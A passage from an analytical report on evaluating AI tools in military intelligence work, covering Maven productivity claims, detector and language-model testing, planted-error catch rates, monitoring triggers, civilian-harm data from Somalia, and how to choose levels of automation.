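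The figure of 2,000 also needs careful interpretation. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary compiled as the invasion ended, counts 1,966 people in the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003. They were the whole centre's staff, who planned tanker flights, airlift, reconnaissance and rescues as well as strikes. Over 30 days the campaign involved 41,404 sorties. Only 156 missions went against time-sensitive targets, meaning leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against other targets that were mobile or otherwise important.

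The cell that handled time-sensitive targets was one part of the centre. It worked with the centre's other planners before any attack went ahead, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. Probasco does not say where her 2,000 comes from, but it matches the centre's total, which suggests that someone compared a small targeting cell with an entire air headquarters. If so, the saving is much smaller than a hundredfold. The 842 missions of both kinds also come to only about 28 a day, a rate that a small cell might match without exceptional software.

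The count of 20 is also narrow, because at least 21 companies worked on the system and Probasco's team saw several of their engineers working beside the soldiers during the exercise. Much else had improved since 2003, including sensors, communications and access to satellite images, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. Nobody has published how many real targets the 20 people missed, how many false ones they accepted, or how long they could have kept up the pace.

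In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen repeat the claim without these details and call it the "most striking" public measure of Maven's productivity. They add no measurement of their own, so their article does not confirm it. It is still credible that Maven removed a great deal of clerical work. According to the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley, people used to move detections by hand between the older systems that Maven replaced.

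Some other headline figures measure elapsed time, not labour. The US Army stated that, in a 2020 trial, AI cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Convery (2021), in *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield*, cautions that this was one engagement in a test environment. A faster process may need as many analysts as a slower one if they have to be ready at every moment.

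### Consultants' estimates

A unit without its own measurements may be tempted to use consultants' estimates of hours saved. The consultancy Deloitte calculated that AI could save an all-source analyst up to 364 hours a year, or more than 45 working days. Despite its precision, this figure comes from a model rather than from timing analysts with and without a tool.

The model starts from a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Few intelligence analysts had answered the department's survey, so the consultants added tasks from similar jobs, such as police investigator. They divided the tasks between two typical kinds of analyst and roughly estimated the effort each task takes. They then scored how easily a machine could do each task, using a formula from their earlier research on government work. Tasks that need creativity, dealing with people or manual skill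 scored low. The 364-hour estimate comes from these scores and applies to one of the two kinds of analyst.

Such a model can help a manager decide which tasks to look at first. It can't show whether a particular tool works on a unit's data, and its results depend on rough estimates of effort. Deloitte does project work for security agencies, so it has a commercial interest in their adopting AI.

The same article also describes cases in which the expected savings did not appear. When American health care moved to electronic patient records, nurses and clerical staff saved time, but doctors spent longer on documentation because some of the clerical work had moved to them. Measuring only the nurses' time would have made the change look like a success. At one federal agency, a pilot system generated leads for investigators, who were also producing their own. They had too little time to follow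 up both and rarely used the system's leads, so the agency had paid for a tool that hardly changed their workload.

The Associated Press found that automating company earnings reports cut its journalists' workload by 20 per cent, and errors in those stories fell even as the number of stories rose. Earnings reports follow a fixed format and draw on published figures, so this result may apply better to a routine daily summary than to an assessment of an enemy's intentions.

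### How new work fills the time saved

Even a real saving may not last, because a commander who learns that the illustration unit now finishes its review in 20 hours has a reason to send it more images. The number of tiles might, for example, rise fivefold, with the same share of them containing objects.

| With the detector | 6,000 tiles | 30,000 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Objects present | 120 | 600 |
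| Alerts | 402 | 2,010 |
| Review time | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| Writing up | 9 hours | 43 hours |
| Objects found | 103 | 513 |
| Objects missed | 17 | 87 |

The analysts now spend as long on review as they did before the unit bought the detector, and they have five times as many finds to write up. The two tasks together need 143 hours, but the unit has only 120, so the analysts will probably hurry the reviews.

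The commander still benefits, because 513 located objects are more useful than 103. But the map now omits 87 objects instead of 17, and a commander who sees 513 symbols may assume that it is complete. If the extra tiles came from areas where objects are rarer, the analysts would face nearly as many false alarms but find far fewer objects.

Convery, writing for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says that software that directs sensors and recognises targets improves collection, which meets the immediate need but also gives analysts more information to interpret. Deloitte expects that time savings will not shrink the workforce or the budget, because "there is always another problem that demands attention".

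Maven's recent history fits this pattern. CSIS reports that the US military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure output, and neither account shows that anyone's workload fell. "Processing" a target may also mean much less than approving a strike on it.

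If a proper check of one target took a person half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours and checking 5,000 would take 2,500, the work of more than 300 people on eight-hour shifts. Manson is concerned that the pace is eroding the military's ability to verify and cross-check. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they wanted firing units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

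Some claimed savings are for work that nobody would have done. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Robert Cardillo, a former head of the US agency for satellite intelligence, estimated that it would take eight million analysts to exploit by hand the commercial imagery expected over 20 years. Since no government would have hired that many, a detector that searches this material extends what a unit can cover but doesn't free any of its analysts' hours. The wider coverage may be an excellent reason to buy the detector, but it adds work because people have to review alerts from images they would never have opened.

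A unit that wants to keep the time automation saves therefore has to decide in advance how to use it. It could cap the number of alerts per analyst, or reserve some of the freed hours for second looks and rest. Otherwise, those hours will probably go to the next request for coverage.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation also changes the kind of work that remains. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this change in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power plants and aircraft that researchers still cite for nearly every kind of automation. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove as much of the operator's job as they can. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with a collection of tasks that includes the hardest cases and that nobody designed as a job.

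Automation also gives the operator the new task of monitoring the system and stepping in when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at watching for rare events, as research on the vigilance decrement had already shown. She added that people get worse at tasks they rarely do by hand, so the operator may be out of practice when they have to take over.

Her argument goes further where the machine makes decisions. Organisations often install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, or weigh it faster. A person then can't check its decisions by repeating the work, and can only judge whether the result looks plausible. In intelligence, a deceptive enemy will try to make false information look plausible.

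Bainbridge was writing about operators who control physical processes and may have only seconds to respond, whereas an imagery analyst can often set a doubtful tile aside and return to it. Automation can also remove work that was dull and easy to get wrong, such as copying coordinates between systems, and leave nothing difficult in its place. Her argument applies most strongly when a tool takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves the hard parts to the analyst.

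In the illustration unit, the detector removes the easy tiles and leaves the harder ones for analysts. Before, an analyst went through 500 tiles a shift, and nearly all of them were fields, roofs and empty roads that needed only a glance. These kept the average review time down to one minute. Now the same analyst gets about 34 alerts. Roughly 25 of them are false, but each shows something that resembles a vehicle. If the unit's manager multiplied the 402 alerts by the old average, the estimate would be under seven hours of review instead of 20. Timing analysts as they judge a few hundred of the detector's alerts would give a better figure.

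## Testing the tool and its users before and during service

The estimate of 20 hours of review assumes that the illustration unit's detector finds 90 per cent of the objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the empty tiles. A real unit would usually get such numbers from the manufacturer, which measured them on images it chose. Before its analysts stop opening the tiles without alerts, the unit needs to know how well the detector works with the unit's sensor and terrain, in the current season's weather, and against an enemy who hides.

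### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for a military detector come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times repeats the figures, reporting that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

Military Times doesn't give the number of images, the sensor or the false-alarm rate. "Accuracy" here probably means the share of objects that Maven identified correctly. It is unlikely to mean the share of all images judged correctly, because a detector that never raised an alert would judge 98 per cent of the illustration unit's tiles correctly. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell how much checking the tool required. Military Times gives only an overall figure for analysts, so the gap between them and Maven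 in fog or snow is also unknown.

The figures are also old. Bloomberg published them before Maven began using language models in late 2024, and the developers have probably retrained the detectors since. No comparable public figure seems to exist for the 2026 system, so outsiders can't say how much it has improved.

The first Maven models did worse in unfamiliar places. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing a book by Katrina Manson, puts their detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent.

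A change of camera can have the same effect as a change of terrain. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting tool to the news site Defense One. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle, then tested it on images from another sensor that showed several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data. A unit should therefore check a tool's confidence scores as well as its alerts. Of 100 alerts that the tool scores at 90 per cent, about 90 should be real.

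The test also has to match the decision the commander will use the tool for. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been on his way home in the vehicle with two friends. The attack killed both friends, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is true, a test of vehicle detection would count the alert as a hit, because it checks only whether there was a vehicle, not whether the people in it were fighters.

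### Camouflage, decoys and old data

Suppose the unit in the illustration tests its detector on 300 objects whose positions the unit already knows. The detector finds 270 of them, the 90 per cent that the manufacturer promised. The unit then sorts the results by condition.

| Condition | Objects | Found | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear weather | 220 | 211 | 96% | 92–98% |
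| Woodland | 50 | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Under nets | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Snow | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17–69% |

The average is high because most of the test objects stood in the open. If the missile battery is under nets in a forest, the unit should expect a much lower hit rate, and 20 objects are too few to estimate how much lower. The next test should contain more netted vehicles, even though that will lower the detector's average.

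Ukrainian experience supports this kind of sorting. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His figure is a practitioner's impression about drones at the front, which have less time and poorer pictures than an imagery unit.

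People can also defeat a detector in ways that its developers never thought to test. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detector on Marines who walked around it, then asked eight Marines to approach and touch the robot undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector had learned only what walking people look like, so it missed a moving box that a human guard would have spotted at once.

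Decoys cause the opposite error. An inflatable launcher has the right shape, so a detector that relies on shape will flag it, perhaps with high confidence. A unit can test for this by photographing friendly vehicles, some under nets, beside dummies. Heat, radar returns or fresh tracks may distinguish the real launchers, but only if the tool or the analyst receives that information.

Tests on labelled images can't find errors that come from old data. A detector may correctly identify vehicles in an image even though they left a week ago, and a targeting tool may repeat an outdated database entry. The Decoder reports that before the strike on the school in Minab, an analyst had recorded changes at the site, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. A unit can look for such errors by drawing a random sample of records, noting when someone last compared each one with a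 recent image, and repeating the comparison.

### Errors of language models

A language model's paragraphs can be wrong in several ways at once, unlike the box a detector draws, which is either right or wrong. They may contain invented facts, omit a source's qualifications, or include words such as "probably" in a sense that readers don't share.

The largest recent check for invented facts concerned news, which resembles the press material that all-source analysts use. Journalists in 18 countries evaluated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. About 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and out-of-date information, and 31 per cent had serious problems with their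 sources. The assistants were consumer versions from mid-2025, so newer models, or tools that search only a unit's own reports, may do better.

Restricting a tool to trusted documents doesn't remove the problem, however. The AI search in the Bundeswehr University experiment could draw only on the texts it was given, and it still gave false answers when the correct answer was "nothing". A unit's test should include many questions of this kind, because a commander will often ask about something that hasn't happened.

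Lost qualifications are harder to notice because every word of the summary may have a basis in the source. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee looked for them in 4,900 summaries from ten models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). A typical error was to turn a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. The odds of such an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to be accurate made overgeneralisation more common. Intelligence reports depend on similar qualifications. If an analyst writes that the battery "probably left on Tuesday night, according to one source", and the summary says that it left on Tuesday, the commander isn't told that the claim is uncertain or that it rests on one source.

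People in intelligence have misunderstood each other's probability words for decades. US intelligence agencies now define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the numbers that people and models, including GPT-4, gave to such words. The models agreed with people on some words and differed on others, and their numbers changed when the prompt was in Chinese. Those models are now obsolete, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

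A model may use words like "likely" as the agencies define them and still predict events poorly. To check this, a unit can collect the statements that a tool labelled "likely" and count how many came true. The unit would need many such statements. If 14 out of 20 came true, the rate would be 70 per cent, which is within the official range, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 48 to 85 per cent, which is wider than that range.

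Many current models can also interpret images, and in November 2026 the evaluation company Vals published tests of models from eight companies in simulated military scenarios. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the models regularly misidentified civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets. They also misidentified the Minab school as a military target, even in satellite images as recent as 2025. Anthropic, whose models performed worst, replied that the evaluation tested image recognition, not competence in real operations. The cases were hypothetical and some of the images were synthetic, so the results don't give an error rate for any system in service. They do show that knowing a model's general ability is a poor substitute for testing it on the task itself.

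To test a summarising tool, the illustration unit could have an analyst compare each claim in a summary with the source and mark it as supported, altered, stripped of a qualification or invented. A second analyst should list what the summary left out, because checking only the claims in the summary doesn't reveal omissions.

### How many trials a claim needs

A tool that makes no mistakes during testing may still make them often enough in service to matter. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of completing 300 trials without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 trials without an error show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

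Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n clean trials, the upper limit is about 3/n.

| Trials without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

With one error, the unit would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show an error rate below 1 per cent. It must also set the number of trials beforehand, because a tester who can stop at any time may stop just after a lucky run.

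These tests take up analysts' time. If it takes ten minutes to check one summary against its sources, 300 summaries take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500, which is more than four full shifts for all twelve analysts. Few units can spare that much time for each tool, let alone for each new version. They can pool their results with other units that use the same tool under the same conditions, or they can accept that they have only shown an error rate of no more than 1 per cent and treat the tool accordingly. At Maven's reported volume of 6 million pages a day, errors on 0.1 per cent of pages would mean 6,000 errors a day.

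The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Three hundred tiles from one flight over one valley share the same light, season and vehicles, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. Error-free trials on open ground are not evidence of how the tool will perform in snow.

### Planting known errors

In service, results depend on both the tool and the analysts. Even an excellent detector can do harm if nobody questions its rare mistakes, while alert reviewers may make a mediocre one safe to use. The catch rate is the share of the tool's errors that human reviewers find. A unit can measure it by planting errors, much as it can use tiles with known contents to measure how many objects its analysts miss.

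Suppose a supervisor in the illustration unit slips 50 false alarms into the normal flow of alerts over several shifts. The alarms are old tiles showing farm machinery, shadows or wrecks, and the supervisor knows that none contains a military vehicle. The analysts reject 40 of them, a catch rate of 80 per cent. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67 to 89 per cent. The supervisor would need to plant about 250 false alarms to narrow the margin to about 5 points either way.

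The detector raises 294 false alarms a shift. At a catch rate of 80 per cent, about 59 of them would get past the analysts and into the unit's reports, beside the 103 real objects. At the ends of the interval, the number would be about 32 or 97. More than a third of the objects on the commander's map could therefore be false, which the detector's own error rates would not have revealed. (The catch rate also helps determine how much a unit can safely hand over.)

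A few precautions make the result more trustworthy:

- The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. Reviewers will catch an absurd error far more easily than a plausible one.
- They should be rare enough that analysts don't start looking for them. If errors suddenly become common, people check more carefully than usual.
- The supervisor should also plant correct alerts. An analyst who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent and is useless.
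- Some should appear late in the night shift, when detection is likely to be worst.
- Someone must keep a list and remove every planted item before a report leaves the unit.

Planted misses need a separate test, because analysts who open only the flagged tiles will catch none of them, and a single catch rate for all errors would not show this. For a summarising tool, the supervisor can add an invented unit name to a summary, delete a "probably" and leave out a report, then record a catch rate for each.

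The way a unit introduces a tool can affect how closely its analysts check it later. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) showed people 25 images with a simulated classifier's labels and then had them evaluate its work. Participants who had seen only images on which the classifier was highly confident changed fewer labels afterwards and trusted the classifier more. A demonstration on clear pictures of parked tanks could have the same effect on an imagery unit, so the demonstration should include difficult images and some of the tool's known mistakes. The participants were not studying real targets, and the size of the effect may differ for trained analysts.

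### What to watch in service

A test shows only what the tool, its users and the enemy were like on the day of the test. Afterwards, the unit needs signs of change that are easy to collect, and the simplest come from its own logs.

The override rate is the share of the tool's outputs that analysts reject. In the illustration unit, analysts with an 80 per cent catch rate reject about 240 of the 402 alerts, or 60 per cent. A fall to 40 per cent could mean that the detector has improved, or that tired analysts are accepting whatever it flags. Review times help to distinguish the two. If the average review has dropped from three minutes to one while the number of alerts is unchanged, the analysts have probably stopped checking properly, and a fresh batch of planted errors can confirm this.

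Complaints can reveal errors that logs can't, such as when a patrol finds an empty field where the map shows a launcher. They are useful only if someone records and investigates them. Internal US Africa Command documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that American and allied attacks in Somalia had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year. Some of the reports may have been wrong, but a unit that relied on the official total would have had nothing to investigate. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that the Pentagon cut the civilian casualty assessment team at US Central Command from ten people to one early in 2026.

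A unit should run a new test when conditions change, even if all the other signs look normal. The change may be a new sensor, the first snow, a move to another region, or an enemy who has started to use nets. Analysts may also be unable to see the change, as when a supplier replaces the language model but keeps the same interface. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that users must be able to interpret an algorithm's output in light of its training data to recognise patterns of civilian harm. A unit should ask the supplier for a list of the terrains, seasons and sensors in that data, and compare it with each new mission.

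Before deploying the tool, the unit should decide which signs should trigger a lower level of automation, because after an error, people who depend on the time saved will find reasons not to lower it. The triggers below are invented for the example unit.

| Sign | Normal | Trigger | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted false alarms caught, out of 50 | 40 | 34 or fewer | A second analyst reviews every confirmed alert |
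| Typical time per review | 3 minutes | Under 90 seconds for a whole shift | Supervisor plants errors and checks the workload |
| Alerts per shift | About 400 | Over 500 or under 300 | Analysts open all tiles from the affected area |
| Sensor, region, season or software | As tested | Any change | Detector only highlights until it passes a new test |
| False or missed target with serious consequences | None | One | Detector stops filtering until the unit knows the cause |

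The first trigger shows how to choose such a number. If the true catch rate is still 80 per cent, chance alone will produce 34 or fewer catches about 3 per cent of the time. If the rate has fallen to 60 per cent, the test will detect the fall about nine times in ten. A higher trigger would detect smaller declines but raise more false alarms.

Lowering the level of automation means viewing every tile, which takes 100 hours instead of 20. A unit that has given up the 80 freed hours can't go back, so it couldn't act on its triggers. A unit can reduce the extra hours by returning to manual review only for the affected terrain or sensor.

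Software companies have a similar practice, the "error budget", which Hudson describes in Foreign Policy in Focus. Once failures exceed an agreed level, the company stops releasing new versions of a service until it understands the problem. Hudson asks why the US military has no equally clear public requirement to slow Maven down after grave civilian harm. The military may have a secret rule. Counting failures also works less well for rare disasters than for website outages, because the acceptable number of mistaken strikes on civilians would have to be close to zero.

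### The Airwars study of Somalia

Armed forces publish little of their own monitoring, so outsiders have tried to judge Maven by what happened after it arrived. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties from air strikes, released one such analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), in November 2026. The Intercept jointly published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. *Maven's dawn* starts from Manson's report that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017.

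Airwars records alleged US strikes in Somalia and the civilian harm reported from each. Shabibi used this record to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the last row is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
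| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect strikes that were more harmful on average. The rise in the share of strikes that were harmful, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, is uncertain because it compares about 9 harmful strikes with a little over 30. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap of that size would occur by chance in roughly one in five such comparisons.

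Other changes could explain both increases. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which The Intercept (2019) linked to looser targeting standards. Strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Shabibi's article itself says that these factors contributed.

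Maven may still have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, which can lead to more civilian deaths even if each strike is as accurate as before. But the looser rules would also have led to more strikes, and a comparison of two periods can't separate the two causes. Since Airwars records strikes individually, a researcher could compare the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months that followed, although the numbers would be small. Comparing strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules would be better still, but the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified.

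The study also challenges the opposite claim, that AI makes strikes more precise. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, even though its developers first trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, which should have given it an advantage there. These data are too weak to rule out a modest benefit, but those who claim one have not published better data.

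The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures. The US military's count of civilian casualties in Somalia was far lower than Airwars's. In February 2020, Africa Command still maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids there had caused only two, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars reported in March 2026 that the military said it had no way of knowing whether particular strikes in Iraq in 2024 had used AI. If that is also true of Somalia, the military can't compare strikes with and without Maven there either.

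## Setting the level of automation from the risk

A unit that has tested its detector and its reviewers knows roughly how often each is wrong. It must also consider the consequences of a mistake when deciding how much the detector may do alone. A tool that mislabels one building in twenty may be good enough for keeping a map up to date but far too unreliable for choosing what to bomb.

### A procedure for choosing a level

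Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered their four stages as the basis of a procedure for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They started from the observation that automation changes people's work as well as taking over part of it, so a tool's accuracy can't settle the matter alone. The procedure has five steps:

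1. Pick one of the four stages of the task.
2. Propose a level of automation for that stage.
3. Ask what this level would do to the people involved. The main concerns are their workload, their situation awareness (how well they know what is going on), their complacency and the loss of their skills.
4. Ask how reliable the tool is and what a wrong decision or action would cost.
5. Revise the level and repeat the third and fourth steps until no serious objection remains.

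The illustration unit's detector works at the stage of acquiring information. The manager first proposes a high level of automation, at which the detector filters the tiles and analysts open only the 402 it flags. This reduces workload by cutting viewing time from 100 hours to 20, but it does worse on the other three concerns. Analysts who never see the empty roads lose their sense of a normal day, and may not notice that the usual supply trucks have stopped coming. They may start to assume that a tile without an alert is empty. They also get much less practice at reading images.

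The problem at the fourth step is that the detector misses many hidden objects. In the unit's tests, it found 96 per cent of the objects on open ground but only 60 per cent of those under nets, and the missile battery that worries the commander is probably under nets in a wood. The manager therefore lets the detector filter only the tiles that show open ground in clear weather. In woodland and snow, it only highlights possible objects, and analysts view every tile. If a fifth of the tiles show woodland or snow, viewing takes about 39 hours. The unit saves 19 fewer hours than the 80 it had hoped for, but people still search the ground where the detector is weakest.

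### The 2014 meta-analysis

The third step requires a manager to predict how people will react to a tool. In 2014 the Berlin psychologist Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it worked at a higher level within a stage, or if it also covered a later stage. The pattern was that more automation improves results while the tool works and makes them worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later compared this, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, to trees, which fall harder the taller they are.

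The 2014 team measured the pattern with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. A tau of +1 means the score rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent order.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
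| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first result is the firmest. The overall fall in workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reported workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four. A unit can't assume that a tool will reduce workload, and should repeat its own workload measurements after installing one.

The harm grew most when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people who have to choose an action must first understand the situation, and that this understanding helps them when the automation breaks down. In intelligence work, the boundary lies between a tool that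 marks four possible launchers and one that recommends which of them to attack.

The −0.90 figure needs caution because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both run by members of the same team. Tau also does not measure the size of an effect. A drop from 95 to 90 per cent correct counts the same as a drop from 95 to 20 per cent if both are statistically significant.

A "breakdown" in these experiments meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. An intelligence tool more often fails by producing a wrong answer that looks like its correct ones. An analyst notices at once if the detector stops working, but may never notice that it has labeled a fuel truck as a launcher. The meta-analysis included people who followed wrong advice, but it counted their errors as signs of poor situation awareness, and its results for situation awareness were weaker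 and more mixed.

### Challenges from nuclear plants and cockpits

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in industrial plants, doubt that the pattern holds for professionals. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four tested Air Force personnel on a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four (with airline pilots), made no difference in two and worsened it in one. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people coped after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no difference.

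The two researchers then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed nuclear operators followed realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a plant control room. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. Neither their workload nor their performance during failures changed as expected.

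Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in the experiment never failed. It helped crews work through their procedures when a valve in the plant failed. Good automation might well help people deal with a fault elsewhere, but that doesn't show how they would cope if the automation itself gave wrong instructions. The awareness questions were also about which readings mattered, rather than what those readings currently were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more cut off from the process at higher levels of automation. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that the evidence for complex workplaces remains ambiguous, and that their original meta-analysis included no real operators.

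Both sides may be right about different failures. If a bridge collapses and analysts need every report on the alternative routes, a highly automated search tool that works will probably help them, as the procedure system helped the nuclear crews. If the tool invents a route, the older results are the better guide. None of the experiments on either side tested intelligence analysts, so a unit should be more cautious about automating beyond the boundary between analysis and decision, and use its own planted errors to test whether that boundary matters in its work.

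Another complaint is about the levels themselves. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had given their pilots rigid definitions of automation levels and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on a cockpit's automatic systems in many combinations, which don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* adds that some schemes give no clear level to a system that is highly automated in choosing but not in acting, and that some distinctions between levels require specialist knowledge of human perception.

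An intelligence unit can avoid most disputes over a tool's automation level by writing down what the tool does. The facts that matter most in practice are whether analysts still see the raw material, whether the tool acts before a person approves, and who can stop it. A manager who knows these facts for each of the tool's functions has the information that the level was meant to convey.

### When a review is worth the time

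The procedure leaves open how to weigh reliability against the cost of an error. For one decision that comes up constantly, whether a person should check an output before anyone uses it, simple arithmetic is enough. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output is wrong
- *h*, the reviewers' catch rate
- *C*, the cost of an error that somebody acts on
- *r*, the cost of one review

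Without a review, the expected loss on each output is *p* × *C*. With a review, the unit pays *r* every time, and the errors that slip past the reviewer still cost *p* × (1 − *h*) × *C*. Subtracting one from the other shows that a review pays when

*p* × *h* × *C* > *r*

Suppose a false symbol on the illustration unit's map takes up an hour of staff time, because someone has to divert a drone, correct the map and warn everyone who has used it. A review takes three minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors. Reviews then save time overall if the tool is wrong more than 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.25 per cent, of the time. If the reviewers are so tired that they catch only 10 per cent of errors, reviews save time only if the tool is wrong more than 50 per cent of the time.

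| Catch rate | Threshold for *p* if an error costs 1 hour | Threshold for *p* if an error costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | Never worth it | 10% |

As the bottom rows show, a unit can spend many hours on reviews that achieve almost nothing because the reviewers are too rushed to catch much. This is a common problem. If errors have serious consequences, improving the catch rate makes more sense than dropping the reviews, though a manager may read the table as permission to drop them.

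Of the detector's 402 alerts, 294 are false, so *p* is 73 per cent. Each review takes three minutes and saves 35 on average, so reviewing every alert is clearly worthwhile. If the detector's confidence scores were reliable, the unit could skip alerts that were at least 97 per cent likely to be real, since reviewing those would save less than a minute and a half each. But confidence scores can be badly wrong, as they were with the experimental Air Force tool.

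The same arithmetic applies to the 5,598 tiles that the detector didn't flag. They contain about 12 objects, so the chance that any one tile contains an object is 0.2 per cent. An analyst takes one minute to look at a tile and finds about 85 per cent of the objects present. Opening all of these tiles is therefore worthwhile only if missing an object is worse than losing about nine hours of staff time, which is surely true of a missile launcher but probably not of a parked truck. If the objects are under nets and the detector finds only 60 per cent of them, the chance that an unflagged tile contains one rises to almost 0.9 per cent, and the threshold falls to a little over two hours. This result supports the manager's decision to have people search the woods.

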